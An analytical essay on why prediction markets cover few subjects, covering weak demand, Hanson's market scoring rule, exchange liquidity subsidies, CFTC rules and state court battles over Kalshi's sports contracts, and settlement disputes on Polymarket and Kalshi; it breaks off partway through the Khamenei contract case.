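Savers buy shares and bonds because these produce income over time. A prediction market produces none, since every dollar one trader wins comes from another trader, and the exchange takes a fee. Interest on positions makes waiting less costly but gives a saver no reason to prefer an event contract to a bank account. Gamblers will accept a bet that loses money on average if it is fun, and most of them find betting on a football game more fun than betting on vaccine uptake.

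That leaves the sharps, who need someone to win money from. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024) compares sharps and casual traders to sharks and minnows. When only sharps are left, each has reason to wonder why another well-informed trader wants the other side of the trade. The no-trade theorem formalizes this worry. If all traders are rational, and all of them know it, an offer to trade reveals private information and nobody accepts. Whitaker and Mazlish call this an unrealistic limit, but they think a market moves towards it as casual traders leave.

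Small markets also pay badly for good research. In one example, a contract costs 50 cents, an expert thinks it is worth 60, and buying about $100 worth pushes the price to 60. If she pays 55 cents on average, she gets about 182 contracts and an expected profit of $9, or $6 after Kalshi's taker fee, which is too little to pay for an afternoon's work.

Britain offers some evidence that demand matters as well as law. Betting on elections is legal there, yet the betting exchange Betfair had only a few dozen markets on politics and almost none on economics or science. When the essay was written, bets on the 2024 US presidential election totaled about £12 million, roughly what people bet on a single cricket match.

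The essay appeared in May 2024, when only ten contracts on Kalshi had more than $100,000 of volume, and it predicted that prediction markets would not grow much. That prediction was plainly wrong, but where the growth occurred fits the essay's argument better. A 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, by the head of an AI forecasting company, sorted markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026 by whether anyone outside the market could use the answer. It classed 6,797 of them as potentially useful. Trading on these peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and was about $466 million a month in early 2026, while the median market's volume fell from $81,000 to $42,000. The sorting depends on one person's idea of usefulness, and comparing with a presidential election makes later trading look weaker. Still, trading on sport grew enormously over the same period,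 and the potentially useful markets did not share in that growth.

Kalshi's earliest contracts are a smaller example of the same pattern. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it offered weekly questions on Covid cases and vaccinations, much as academic supporters of prediction markets had recommended. Trading averaged $8,000 per market. The Asterisk article found no hospital system or public health agency that had adopted the forecasts.

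### Who pays for the forecast

A forecast can be worth far more to society than traders earn by producing it. Economists call a price on a public website a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep out those who don't pay. Suppose a shipping company reads that the chance of a strait closing has risen to 40% and saves $1 million by rerouting its vessels. The traders who moved the price receive none of that money. They profit only from whoever took the other side of their trades, and in a thin market that profit may be a few dollars.

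An exchange collects fees from traders, so it earns more from a question that 10,000 people want to bet on than from one that 10,000 people want to read about. It could charge readers to see its prices, but a subscriber can share a price with anyone.

This explains a shortage of forecasts only if people want them. The Asterisk author, formerly chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, says the site has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with little effect on institutions. Those forecasts didn't depend on bettors, so thin trading can't explain why officials ignored them. He does find clear demand for forecasts on some subjects, above all wars and other current risks. News outlets quote the market prices on these subjects, and their readers use them for free.

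### Hedgers, institutions and data buyers

My Awesome Newsletter's *Response to "Why prediction markets aren’t popular"* (2024) argues, in reply to Whitaker and Mazlish, that plenty of successful markets have no savers in them. Its examples are weather derivatives and contracts on the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices. Both are zero-sum and actively traded. The VIX contracts took five or six years to attract much trading, so low trading early on is weak evidence that a market will fail.

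The examples are less damaging than they look, because both markets have hedgers. An energy company that loses money in mild winters will accept a slightly bad price for a contract that pays out when the winter is mild. The seller profits on average, and the company gets its insurance. Whitaker and Mazlish accept that hedging can support a market in this way, but they claim that ordinary finance already offers better tools wherever the demand is large. A firm worried about interest rates can use futures on the Federal Reserve's policy rate, and a fund worried about a new law can buy insurance against a fall in the stock market, which also protects it against many other dangers.

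Kalshi now markets its contracts as hedges against risks that are too local for Wall Street. *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge* (Gouker, 2026) reproduces a marketing email about a property manager near the Big Sky ski resort in Montana. He bought No on the resort opening before 22 November, so that a late opening would offset some of his lost bookings. The hedge is sensible, but the email is an advertisement and doesn't show how many other businesses have done the same. There is also demand for hedging within sport. *A $3m Kalshi Trade Matches Lane Kiffin's Bonus Almost to the Dollar* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that five large trades on Louisiana State University's football season would pay out almost exactly the bonus the team's coach would receive for winning the national championship. The match suggests that somebody was insuring against having to pay the bonus.

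Large financial firms are a second possible source of customers. *Prediction Markets Have Big US Ambitions* reports that in early 2026 Tradeweb, an electronic marketplace for bonds, bought a small stake in Kalshi and agreed to show Kalshi's prices to more than 3,000 institutional clients. Institutional trading on Kalshi then rose 4,124% in six months, according to Chernikova in November 2026. Such a steep rise implies a very low starting point, and finance and economics were still a tiny share of Kalshi's volume.

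The Tradeweb deal also shows how an exchange can charge some of the people who read its prices. Anyone can look up one price, but a bank may pay for a fast, complete feed that plugs into its own systems. Burch reports that Kalshi and Polymarket both sell data, with Bloomberg among the customers. Such sales give an exchange a reason to care about prices that people read but seldom trade. The traders who produce those prices don't benefit unless the exchange shares some of the money with them. But the most likely buyers want forecasts of interest rates and elections, which already have the most trading outside sports.

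### Subsidy and Hanson's scoring rule

If traders aren't paid for the value of a forecast, someone who wants the forecast can pay them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, which works even if only one informed person trades. It replaces the order book with an automatic market maker, a program that always offers to trade every outcome. A sponsor covers the program's losses, which can't exceed a limit the sponsor sets in advance.

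Take a question with n possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Let q₁ be the number of $1 contracts that traders hold on the first outcome, q₂ the number on the second, and so on. The rule uses a cost function:

C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a tiny purchase of outcome i is the slope of this function:

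pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

The prices always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses b, which controls how many contracts it takes to move them.

At the start nobody holds anything, so every price is 1/n and C equals b × ln(n). By the close, traders have paid in C(q) − b × ln(n) altogether. If outcome i happens, the sponsor owes them qᵢ dollars, so

sponsor's loss = qᵢ − C(q) + b × ln(n).

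The sum inside C(q) contains e^(qᵢ/b) plus other positive terms, so C(q) is always larger than qᵢ. The loss therefore stays below b × ln(n), however much people trade. It approaches that limit when the final price of the winning outcome is close to $1.

Rearranging the price formula gives qᵢ − C(q) = b × ln(pᵢ), so the sponsor's loss becomes b × ln(n × pᵢ). The sponsor loses money when trading has raised the price of the outcome that happens above its starting value of 1/n, and makes money when trading has lowered it below that, so the subsidy in effect pays for a better forecast.

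For a Yes-or-No question with b = 1,000, the sponsor can lose at most 1,000 × ln(2), or $693. Suppose the price starts at 50 cents and a trader knows that the true chance is 60%. She buys 405 Yes contracts for $223, which raises the price to 60 cents. The contracts pay out $243 on average, so her expected profit is $20. To raise her expected profit from the same correction to $1,000, the sponsor would need to increase b to about 50,000 and set aside about $34,400. Most of that is a reserve, because if trading stops at 60 cents, the sponsor's average loss equals the trader's expected profit of $1,000.

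Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that many sponsors would find a subsidy worthwhile. A subsidy large enough to attract a crowd has to reward many people, while a government or company can hire one good team of forecasters and also get its reasoning. Few decisions change when a forecast moves from 60% to 63%. They see a better case for subsidies where the public would benefit from an open forecast, and mention the economist Scott Sumner's proposal for a subsidised market in US national income. The reply in My Awesome Newsletter points to financial products that governments have already created, such as inflation-linked Treasury bonds, which the US introduced in 1997, and federal crop insurance based on rainfall.

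### What the platforms pay now

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books and mainly subsidise standing offers. Under its Liquidity Incentive Program, Kalshi checks the order book once a second, scores each offer by its size and its closeness to a reference price, and divides a pool of money according to the scores. A trader can earn a share even if nobody accepts her offer. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes a similar scheme with daily payments, in which each market has its own minimum order size, maximum spread and reward. Kalshi also runs an auction, the *Liquidity Provider Program*, in which professional market makers state the least they would accept to support a chosen series of contracts.

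The rewards paid to makers vary widely between markets. 0xinsider's *Liquidity rewards is now live* (2026), a release note from a company that sells trading tools, gives three examples from May 2026. Polymarket was offering makers $1,000 a day on whether the US and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal by the end of the month, and $100 a day on whether the Iranian regime would fall. Kalshi was offering $20 over 11 hours on the next day's high temperature in Boston. That $20 equals the taker fees on about 1,140 contracts at 50 cents, so a quiet weather market can easily cost Kalshi more than it brings in.

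Unlike Hanson's rule, these schemes pay market makers for keeping offers open, whether or not they know anything about Iran. Their offers let better-informed traders buy more before the price moves, and the payments help cover what the makers lose to those traders. Some of the subsidy may therefore reach informed traders, but the exchange is paying for easier trading, with no guarantee that prices will become more accurate.

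Exchanges also spend this money on sport. Kalshi pays market makers in contracts on individual players' performances a share of the fees from combos that include those contracts. When it began charging makers on combos in August 2026, just before the National Football League season, it exempted combos of unrelated outcomes in the league's games. The CFTC issued advice on incentive programmes that month, warning exchanges against secret discounts and selectively available perks such as faster market data, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026).

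## Which contracts regulators permit

A US exchange can list most event contracts without permission by certifying them itself, though the CFTC can then object. Whether the agency objects has depended largely on how its commissioners interpret one short passage of the Commodity Exchange Act, the federal law on derivatives, and their interpretations have varied widely.

### Certification and the special rule

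An exchange with a full CFTC licence can list a contract by sending the agency the contract's terms and a statement that they comply with the Commodity Exchange Act. Among other things, the Act rules out contracts that are easy to manipulate. The filing must arrive before the agency opens on the business day before the listing, so a contract filed early on Monday can trade on Tuesday. The exchange can also ask for approval first, which takes longer.

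Congress added the key passage of the Act, which lawyers call the special rule, in 2010. According to Mondaq's *Rewriting the Rulebook*, it covers event contracts that involve activity unlawful under federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or something similar that the CFTC names in a regulation. The commissioners can bar a contract only if they find that it involves a listed activity and is contrary to the public interest. Inflation, weather, epidemics and scientific results are not on the list.

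In 2011 the CFTC turned this power into a flat ban with Rule 40.11, which banned exchanges from listing contracts in the five named categories. The law firm Cahill points out that the rule neither defined the categories nor required the public-interest analysis in the statute, and that nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute. "Gaming" caused the most trouble because it could mean playing games, which would exclude elections, or gambling on anything, which would cover every event contract, including those on inflation.

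### Films, elections and small stakes

Congress banned futures on box-office takings in July 2010, a month after the CFTC approved the first contracts. In April the agency had licensed two new exchanges to trade them, one from Media Derivatives and one from the brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald. Film investors could have used the contracts to insure against a flop, but Hollywood studios protested that insiders could manipulate the market, and Congress sided with the studios. The Dodd–Frank Act, which also created the special rule, removed box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity, which already excluded onions. The ban is narrow, though. Kalshi has listed contracts on films' review scores, and Polymarket's international exchange has run markets on opening weekends.

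Contracts on elections were the next to be barred. In December 2011 Nadex, a Chicago exchange for small traders, certified contracts on who would win the presidency and which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC prohibited them in April 2012. It reasoned that the contracts involved gaming, because several states treat betting on elections as gambling. It also thought them contrary to the public interest, because nobody can predict an election's economic effects well enough to hedge against them, and because the contracts might give people a financial reason to vote a certain way.

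Neither of those public-interest arguments is very strong. A firm that depends on imports may have a fairly good idea of which candidate would raise tariffs. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so a trader gains next to nothing by voting for her own position. A more realistic worry is that a rich trader might spread false stories to move a price.

Later in 2012 the CFTC sued Intrade, the Irish exchange, for serving Americans without a licence, and Intrade closed its site to them. That left the Iowa Electronic Markets, which operated under no-action letters from 1992 and 1993. The letters limited stakes and described Iowa's market as a research project that takes no commission. PredictIt, a project of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, received its own no-action letter in 2014. That letter also limited stakes, and it capped each contract at 5,000 traders.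 PredictIt's stake limit of $850 was roughly equal to Iowa's 1992 limit of $500 after inflation.

These letters allowed election trading to continue in the US, but they stopped anyone with a better estimate from betting much money on it. Staff could also withdraw the letters, as they did with PredictIt's in August 2022, when they told it to wind up by the following February. Traders and academics sued, and a federal appeals court kept the market open, finding that the agency had probably acted arbitrarily. In 2025 the CFTC let PredictIt raise its betting limit to $3,500 and drop the cap on the number of traders.

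### Kalshi's fight over Congress

In June 2023 Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC opened a review and barred them in September, on much the same grounds as in 2012. The agency counted a bet on a contest between other people as gaming, and added that many states outlaw betting on elections. The commissioners also didn't want a derivatives regulator to have to police elections.

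Kalshi sued, and the case depended on the meaning of "involve". The CFTC applied the word to the trader's act of betting on an election, which is gambling and in many states a crime. Kalshi applied it to the event that decides who gets paid. An election is neither a game nor a crime, so on this reading the special rule doesn't apply. The CFTC's reading lets any state's gambling law put a subject within the agency's power to ban.

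Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled for Kalshi in September 2024. She held that the contracts involved elections, not gaming or unlawful activity. She therefore did not decide whether they were contrary to the public interest, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. The contracts traded for a few hours before an appeals court paused them. On 2 October the appeals court let trading resume because the CFTC had not shown that trading would cause irreparable harm during the appeal. The CFTC dropped the appeal in May 2025, after a new president took office, so no appeals court decided whether Cobb's ruling was correct.

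Sports contracts met less resistance. Nadex, by then owned by Crypto.com, was the competitor that offered them in December 2024. The CFTC opened a review in January 2025 and asked Nadex to suspend the contracts, but issued no order against them, and Kalshi went ahead with its own sports contracts.

### The rules of 2026

The CFTC had meanwhile been trying to replace Rule 40.11. In May 2024, under its previous leadership, it proposed to treat every contract involving a listed activity as automatically contrary to the public interest, and to count elections and sport as gaming. Michael Selig, the current chairman, withdrew that proposal on 4 February 2026 and proposed a replacement, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), on 10 June. In October the agency turned to the definition of a swap, which matters for its dispute with the states. On 4 December it approved a final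 version of the June proposal. The final rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so the 2011 ban in Rule 40.11 stays in force until at least February 2027.

The new definition of "involve" follows the reasoning that won Kalshi its case. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) explains that a contract now involves a listed activity only if an occurrence in that activity, its extent, or a contingency within it determines the settlement. The table applies this definition to five examples. The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the CFTC has not ruled on these contracts.

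| Contract | What decides the payout | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Prices rise by more than 0.3% this month | A government statistic | Not on the list |
| Oil costs over $100 during a war in the Gulf | A market price | Not on the list, although the war may drive the price |
| A party wins the Senate | An election | Not on the list, unless the CFTC counts elections as gaming again |
| Two armies agree a ceasefire by June | An event in a war | War, so the CFTC may review it |
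| A team wins on Sunday | A game | Gaming, if the word covers sport, so the CFTC may review it |

A contract that involves a listed activity is no longer automatically illegal. The commissioners must decide whether it is contrary to the public interest, and if they find that it is, an exchange may not list it. According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), they will weigh benefits such as hedging and price discovery (the information a price gives to people who don't trade) against the risks of manipulation and of trading on inside information. The CFTC must begin a review within 10 days of the listing and finish it within 90.

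For sport, the agency distinguishes broad outcomes from individual actions within a game, where it sees a higher risk of manipulation. One player can throw a bad pitch on purpose, whereas deliberately losing a football match takes several. The June proposal would have allowed most contracts on broad outcomes such as final scores, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*, so the CFTC seems unlikely to restrict the main business of the sports exchanges, though states still might.

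Election contracts also benefit. *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes how the June proposal would change the agency's earlier position on political contracts, which was the basis for its orders against Nadex and Kalshi. The final definition makes it hard for the agency to argue again that a contract involves crime because some state forbids the bet.

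War is the hardest case. A ceasefire contract could help a shipping company hedge, and its price would interest far more people than would trade it. But a small group of officials and officers decide the outcome or know it early. The CFTC's factors therefore weigh both for and against such a contract. An exchange that wants to list one gets a hearing with little idea of the likely result, though it is still better off than under the 2011 rule.

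KPMG's *Prediction Markets* noted that, under the June proposal, people could trade a contract before the CFTC made a final finding against it. If trading continues during a 90-day review, a contract on this week's events will have paid out long before the review ends, so a ban would stop only later contracts of the same kind.

Shaw (2026) criticized the CFTC's new procedure in September, arguing in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that industry-friendly regulators were misapplying the Act and creating red tape for themselves. The complaint has some force. The statute says that the CFTC "may" bar contracts on gaming, and the rule's narrow definition and list of factors give an exchange more grounds to challenge a ban. Selig sees the same features as a virtue and calls the rule a "durable, transparent framework". A later commission could rewrite it, as this one rewrote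 its predecessor's plans, but only after months of public comment.

The CFTC has also started to regulate how exchanges sell their contracts. On 3 December it proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds and payment by credit card. These rules would affect sports contracts most, because exchanges compete with bookmakers for casual customers in sport.

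### The states' case against sports contracts

In March 2025, state regulators began ordering Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts. States license and tax sports betting and set age limits for it, and Kalshi offered something very similar without their permission. Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, a type of derivative, and that state gambling law does not apply to them because Congress gave the CFTC exclusive authority over swaps on licensed exchanges.

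The Act's definition of a swap includes a contract that pays out depending on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Read literally, that covers nearly every event, since even a football result affects ticket sales, bar takings and the share prices of listed clubs. It would also make an ordinary bet with a bookmaker a swap. Federal law requires swaps with the general public to take place on a licensed exchange, so every sportsbook in the country would be breaking it. Judges have been reluctant to conclude that Congress unintentionally outlawed the whole industry.

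Federal appeals courts have split over this.

| Court | Date | Who opposed Kalshi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | April 2026 | New Jersey | 2–1 for Kalshi: the contracts are probably swaps, and federal law displaces state gambling law |
| Ninth Circuit | August 2026 | Nevada | Unanimous against Kalshi: the contracts are probably sports bets and not swaps |
| Ninth Circuit | September 2026 | Two California tribes | Unanimous against Kalshi: the contracts are gaming under the federal law on tribal land |
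| Sixth Circuit | September 2026 | Ohio and Tennessee | 3–0 against Kalshi: the contracts are not swaps, and federal law would not shield them |

Kalshi's win in the Third Circuit was preliminary. ElHachem stresses in *States Cannot Regulate Prediction Markets on Federally Registered Exchanges* (2026) that the court found only a reasonable likelihood that Kalshi would succeed, and sent the case back. Kalshi soon lost in the Ninth and Sixth Circuits, as Tupikova reported in *Ninth Circuit Says Kalshi's Sports Contracts Are Class III Gaming* (2026) and *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law* (2026). The Third Circuit's precedents bind federal courts in three states, while those of the Ninth and Sixth together bind them in thirteen.

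*Kalshi Has a Gambling Problem* (Sweat, 2026) reports that in the Nevada ruling, Judge Ryan Nelson called it "disingenuous" for Kalshi to deny that its contracts are sports bets, and quoted its advertisement for "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". In its 2024 election case, Kalshi had argued that "gaming" means contracts that depend on a game, and that Congress didn't want sports betting on derivatives exchanges, which helped to show that elections were something else. Nelson replied "We agree" and used the argument against the company.

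Judge Lee, who sat on the same panel, was less sure. Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps* reports that he thought some unusual sports events might be part of a swap, but saw no need to decide because Rule 40.11 was in effect and "bars gaming contracts". Once the final rule replaces the flat ban, that reason for ruling against Kalshi will no longer apply, but the others still will, because a CFTC rule about the public interest doesn't settle whether a contract is a swap.

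The October measures were aimed at that question. Tupikova explains in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (2026) that one excludes bets with state-licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap, and the other proposes to add event contracts to it. Together they would answer the objection about outlawing bookmakers. According to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*, the agency was claiming authority over contracts on sport, politics and culture to keep states from regulating them. It is doubtful that judges will accept this. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The carve-out also looks awkward, because the same bet on the same game could be a swap or not depending on whether it was placed with a licensed sportsbook.

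New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September 2026 to review its loss in the Third Circuit. Finance Magnates' *Federal Courts Now Disagree on Kalshi's Sports Contracts* reports that the state had asked for more time in June, hoping that another court would disagree with the Third Circuit and give the justices a conflict to resolve. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia have urged the Court to take the case, as has the National Football League, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026).

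Kalshi's position in the lower courts has since worsened. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the Nevada case, and a Second Circuit panel declined to let Kalshi and Coinbase keep offering sports contracts in New York and Connecticut during their appeals. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog cheers appeals court losses for Kalshi* (2026) reports both decisions, relying on Better Markets, a campaign group that wants the exchanges to lose. On 7 December Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to reject New Jersey's petition, arguing that the petition is premature under the new CFTC rules, according to CoinLab's *Kalshi asks Supreme Court to deny New Jersey's petition* (2026).

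### An exchange without sport

If the Supreme Court sided with the states, Kalshi would have to get gambling licences or stop offering sports contracts wherever state law forbids them. The Ninth Circuit put sport at over 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue. O'Boyle's count of taker fees puts sport's share slightly lower, with about $29 million coming from everything else. In December 2025 alone, 1.55 million accounts did about $6 billion of sports trading, according to CFTC figures that Gayed quotes from the final rule.

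But $29 million understates what Kalshi would have left now. Trading outside sport and combos was roughly $14 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fees on these trades were a little under 1% of face value in 2025, and at that rate the quarter would have brought in around $130 million. Both figures are rough, and some of the money would leave with the sports bettors who also trade other things. Still, an exchange of that size could keep listing elections, inflation and the weather, though it might be less willing to pay market makers in markets that lose money.

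Some of the remaining contracts could also face legal challenges. An inflation figure plainly has economic consequences, so a contract on it fits even a fairly strict definition of a swap. A contract on control of Congress probably fits too, but one on which words a celebrity will use in an interview is harder to justify. Election contracts carry a separate risk because many states ban betting on elections. Nevada doesn't let its own bookmakers take such bets, and its first order to Kalshi covered election contracts as well as sports contracts.

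### Britain, France and Singapore

Britain treats most prediction markets as gambling and licenses them, so Betfair can offer a market on the next prime minister under the same law as one on a horse race. But since 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority has banned firms from selling ordinary customers binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a price passes some level. A contract on where the pound will close on Friday may therefore be illegal to sell to them. US law was nearly the reverse for a long time, restricting contracts on elections more than those on financial prices.

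France licenses online poker and online betting on sport and horse racing, but not betting on elections. After a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump's victory in 2024, the gambling regulator looked into Polymarket, which then blocked bets from France. Singapore goes further and prohibits gambling with any operator it has not licensed, and it blocked Polymarket's website around the start of 2025.

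French law narrows coverage directly, because licensed companies can offer contracts on football but not on politics. Singapore's approach removes the whole exchange, including its inflation contracts.

### How much of the narrowing is due to law

Elections before October 2024 are the clearest case of law keeping a subject off US exchanges. Demand already existed, and politics dominated Kalshi's trading within weeks of the appeals court's decision, helped by a presidential election a month away. War is another case, since licensed US exchanges have had to avoid most contracts on it.

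Regulation does not explain why economics contracts account for so little of Kalshi's trading. Kalshi was always free to offer contracts on inflation and interest rates, and has offered them since it opened, yet these subjects make up a far smaller share of its trading than of its questions. Weather contracts were just as legal and did little better. Trading was also uneven on Polymarket's international exchange, where the special rule has no force and contracts on wars and elections can be listed freely. Sport and esports still made up most of the dollars traded there in October 2026.

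Law played a large part in narrowing coverage, mostly by allowing sports contracts. Non-sports contracts lost their share of Kalshi's trading after January 2025 because the CFTC did not block sports contracts, and no regulator had to remove any others. If the states succeed in blocking sports contracts, coverage would immediately look broader, because politics and economics would make up much larger shares of a smaller exchange, even if trading in inflation contracts did not increase.

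Regulation may hold back permitted subjects in less visible ways, such as by requiring traders to put up a contract's full price. Ten years of regulatory hostility to election markets also gave banks and trading firms little reason to build a business around any event contracts. These effects are hard to measure, but if they were the main obstacle, economics contracts should have gained ground as the CFTC grew friendlier and institutions arrived in 2026. Instead, their share of Kalshi's volume stayed tiny.

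## Question wording, settlement disputes and inside information

Even when regulators allow a subject, a platform needs a question it can settle. A football match has a scheduled end, officials who declare the score, and standing rules for ties and postponements. A question such as "Will the leader be ousted?" lacks all of these. A leader may flee, fall ill, die, or hand over his powers and keep his title, and news outlets may disagree for weeks about what happened. Deciding what counts as an invasion can be just as hard. When US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion, and traders disputed the ruling, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution*.

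### The arithmetic of settlement risk

Traders bet on how the platform will apply the contract's written terms, which may not match the event a reader has in mind. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that a casual reader can't tell how much of a price reflects the event and how much reflects how the platform is expected to rule.

Suppose an event has probability p, and there is a chance e that settlement goes the opposite way, whatever happens. Then

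fair price = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = p + e × (1 − 2p).

If an event has a 40% chance of happening and the market has a 10% chance of settling wrongly, the fair price of a Yes contract is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, or 42 cents. The distortion is only two points because wrong Yes settlements and wrong No settlements nearly cancel out. When an event is unlikely, almost all the possible mistakes are wrong Yes settlements, so the same error rate distorts the price more.

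| True probability | Fair price if e is 1% | Fair price if e is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 40% | 40.2 cents | 42 cents |
| 10% | 10.8 cents | 18 cents |
| 2% | 3.0 cents | 11.6 cents |
| 0.1% | 1.1 cents | 10.1 cents |

Even a 1% risk of wrong settlement makes a one-in-a-thousand event look about eleven times as likely as it is.

Mistakes can also run mainly in one direction. If strict wording creates a 10% chance that a real event won't count, but no chance of a mistaken Yes, a contract on the 40% event is worth 36 cents instead of 42. Readers therefore can't correct a price for these mistakes without reading the contract's terms.

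### How Polymarket decides

Polymarket's international exchange leaves most settlements to outsiders. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within two hours, it becomes final. A challenger must put up an equal bond. NexusFi, a site for traders, explains that the first challenge only restarts the process, while a second sends the question to a vote. Holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, then vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked.

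Voters on the losing side pay a penalty, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). This gives voters an incentive to side with the expected majority, which is usually but not necessarily right.

In March 2025, Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April. No qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed settling the market as Yes. Another user challenged the proposal, but holders of the UMA token voted to uphold it. A single wallet cast roughly 25% of the votes, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Polymarket called the situation "unprecedented" and refused to issue refunds. UMA later restricted proposals to an approved list of users, as The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution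 proposals to whitelisted parties* reports. That should prevent careless proposals, but it doesn't stop a large token holder from swinging a vote.

Once an outcome is clear, a contract on the losing side may cost 2 cents. Someone who found 500,000 of them for sale could buy them for $10,000 and collect $500,000 if the vote went the wrong way. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identified 24 disputed markets in which the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. A Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The link doesn't prove that they voted dishonestly, but voters who also trade can have a financial stake in the outcomes they decide.

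### Which contracts people dispute

Settlement disputes are rare. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 529,408 Polymarket contracts with a usable settlement record and found that users had challenged 1,634 (0.31%). The dispute rate depends heavily on the source of a contract's answer.

| Source of the answer | Share of contracts disputed |
|---|---|
| Automatic price feed on a blockchain | 0.08% |
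| Sports official | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 0.26% |
| The contract's own description | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Whether a person or news outlet uses a keyword | 1.64% |
| Entertainment source, such as a box-office tracker | 3.79% |

The last figure rests on only 18 disputes.

Sport accounts for the largest number of disputes because Polymarket lists so many sports contracts. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputes up to October 2025, of which 31.5% concerned sport, 20.4% politics and 16.7% cryptocurrency. In Mahrous's data, users disputed only 0.12% of contracts on total points or goals in a game.

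Most disputes don't end in a wrong settlement either. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in a ruling of "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the terms allowed one. Therefore, e is probably well below 0.31% for an ordinary contract, and the distortion matters only at very low or very high prices.

Disputes are more common than average among heavily traded questions. Disputed contracts accounted for 8.6% of the volume in the group Mahrous checked, nearly 28 times their share of the listings. People traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and UMA's voters ruled that this was not a suit. In June 2026, a dispute over the word "permanent" delayed settlement of a $345 million contract on peace with Iran,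 as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*. In another case, Strategy, a company that owns a lot of bitcoin, sold some before a 31 May deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards. Polymarket's contract on the sale settled as No, and one trader lost $500,000, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*.

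Better drafting can probably prevent some disputes, but not all. Mahrous found that each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with a clause for unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute of those without one, presumably because writers add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among contracts with these clauses, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes. But when Wen and colleagues gave language models only the rules, the best model predicted disputes with 57% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Many disputes seem to arise from events that the question's writers didn't foresee.

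### The Khamenei contract on Kalshi

Kalshi's own staff decide how its contracts settle, so nobody can buy votes on a settlement. But traders depend on the company's rules and judgement, and both caused problems in February 2026.

In January Kalshi had listed a contract on Iran's ruler, "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?". To avoid offering a contract on assassination or war, Kalshi added a term covering his death. If Khamenei left office solely because he died, the contract would pay the last price traded before his death. If Kalshi thought that price unfair, its Outcome Review Committee would choose another.

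This term changes what the price means. Let r be the chance that he leaves alive before the deadline and d the chance that he dies in office. If he dies, the contract pays its own earlier price, P, so

P = r + d × P, which gives P = r / (1 − d).

With r at 1% and d at 20%, there is a 21% chance that he will be gone, but the contract is worth only 1.25 cents. Someone who took the contract's title at face value would have badly underestimated the chance that he will be gone.

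US and Israeli forces struck Iran early on Saturday 28 February, and unconfirmed reports soon spread that they had killed Khamenei. Trading in Kalshi's contract on his removal continued for hours. Kalshi kept the contract on its front page and posted that the odds had reached 68%. Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* reported around $20 million of trading that day, on top of about $30 million before it.

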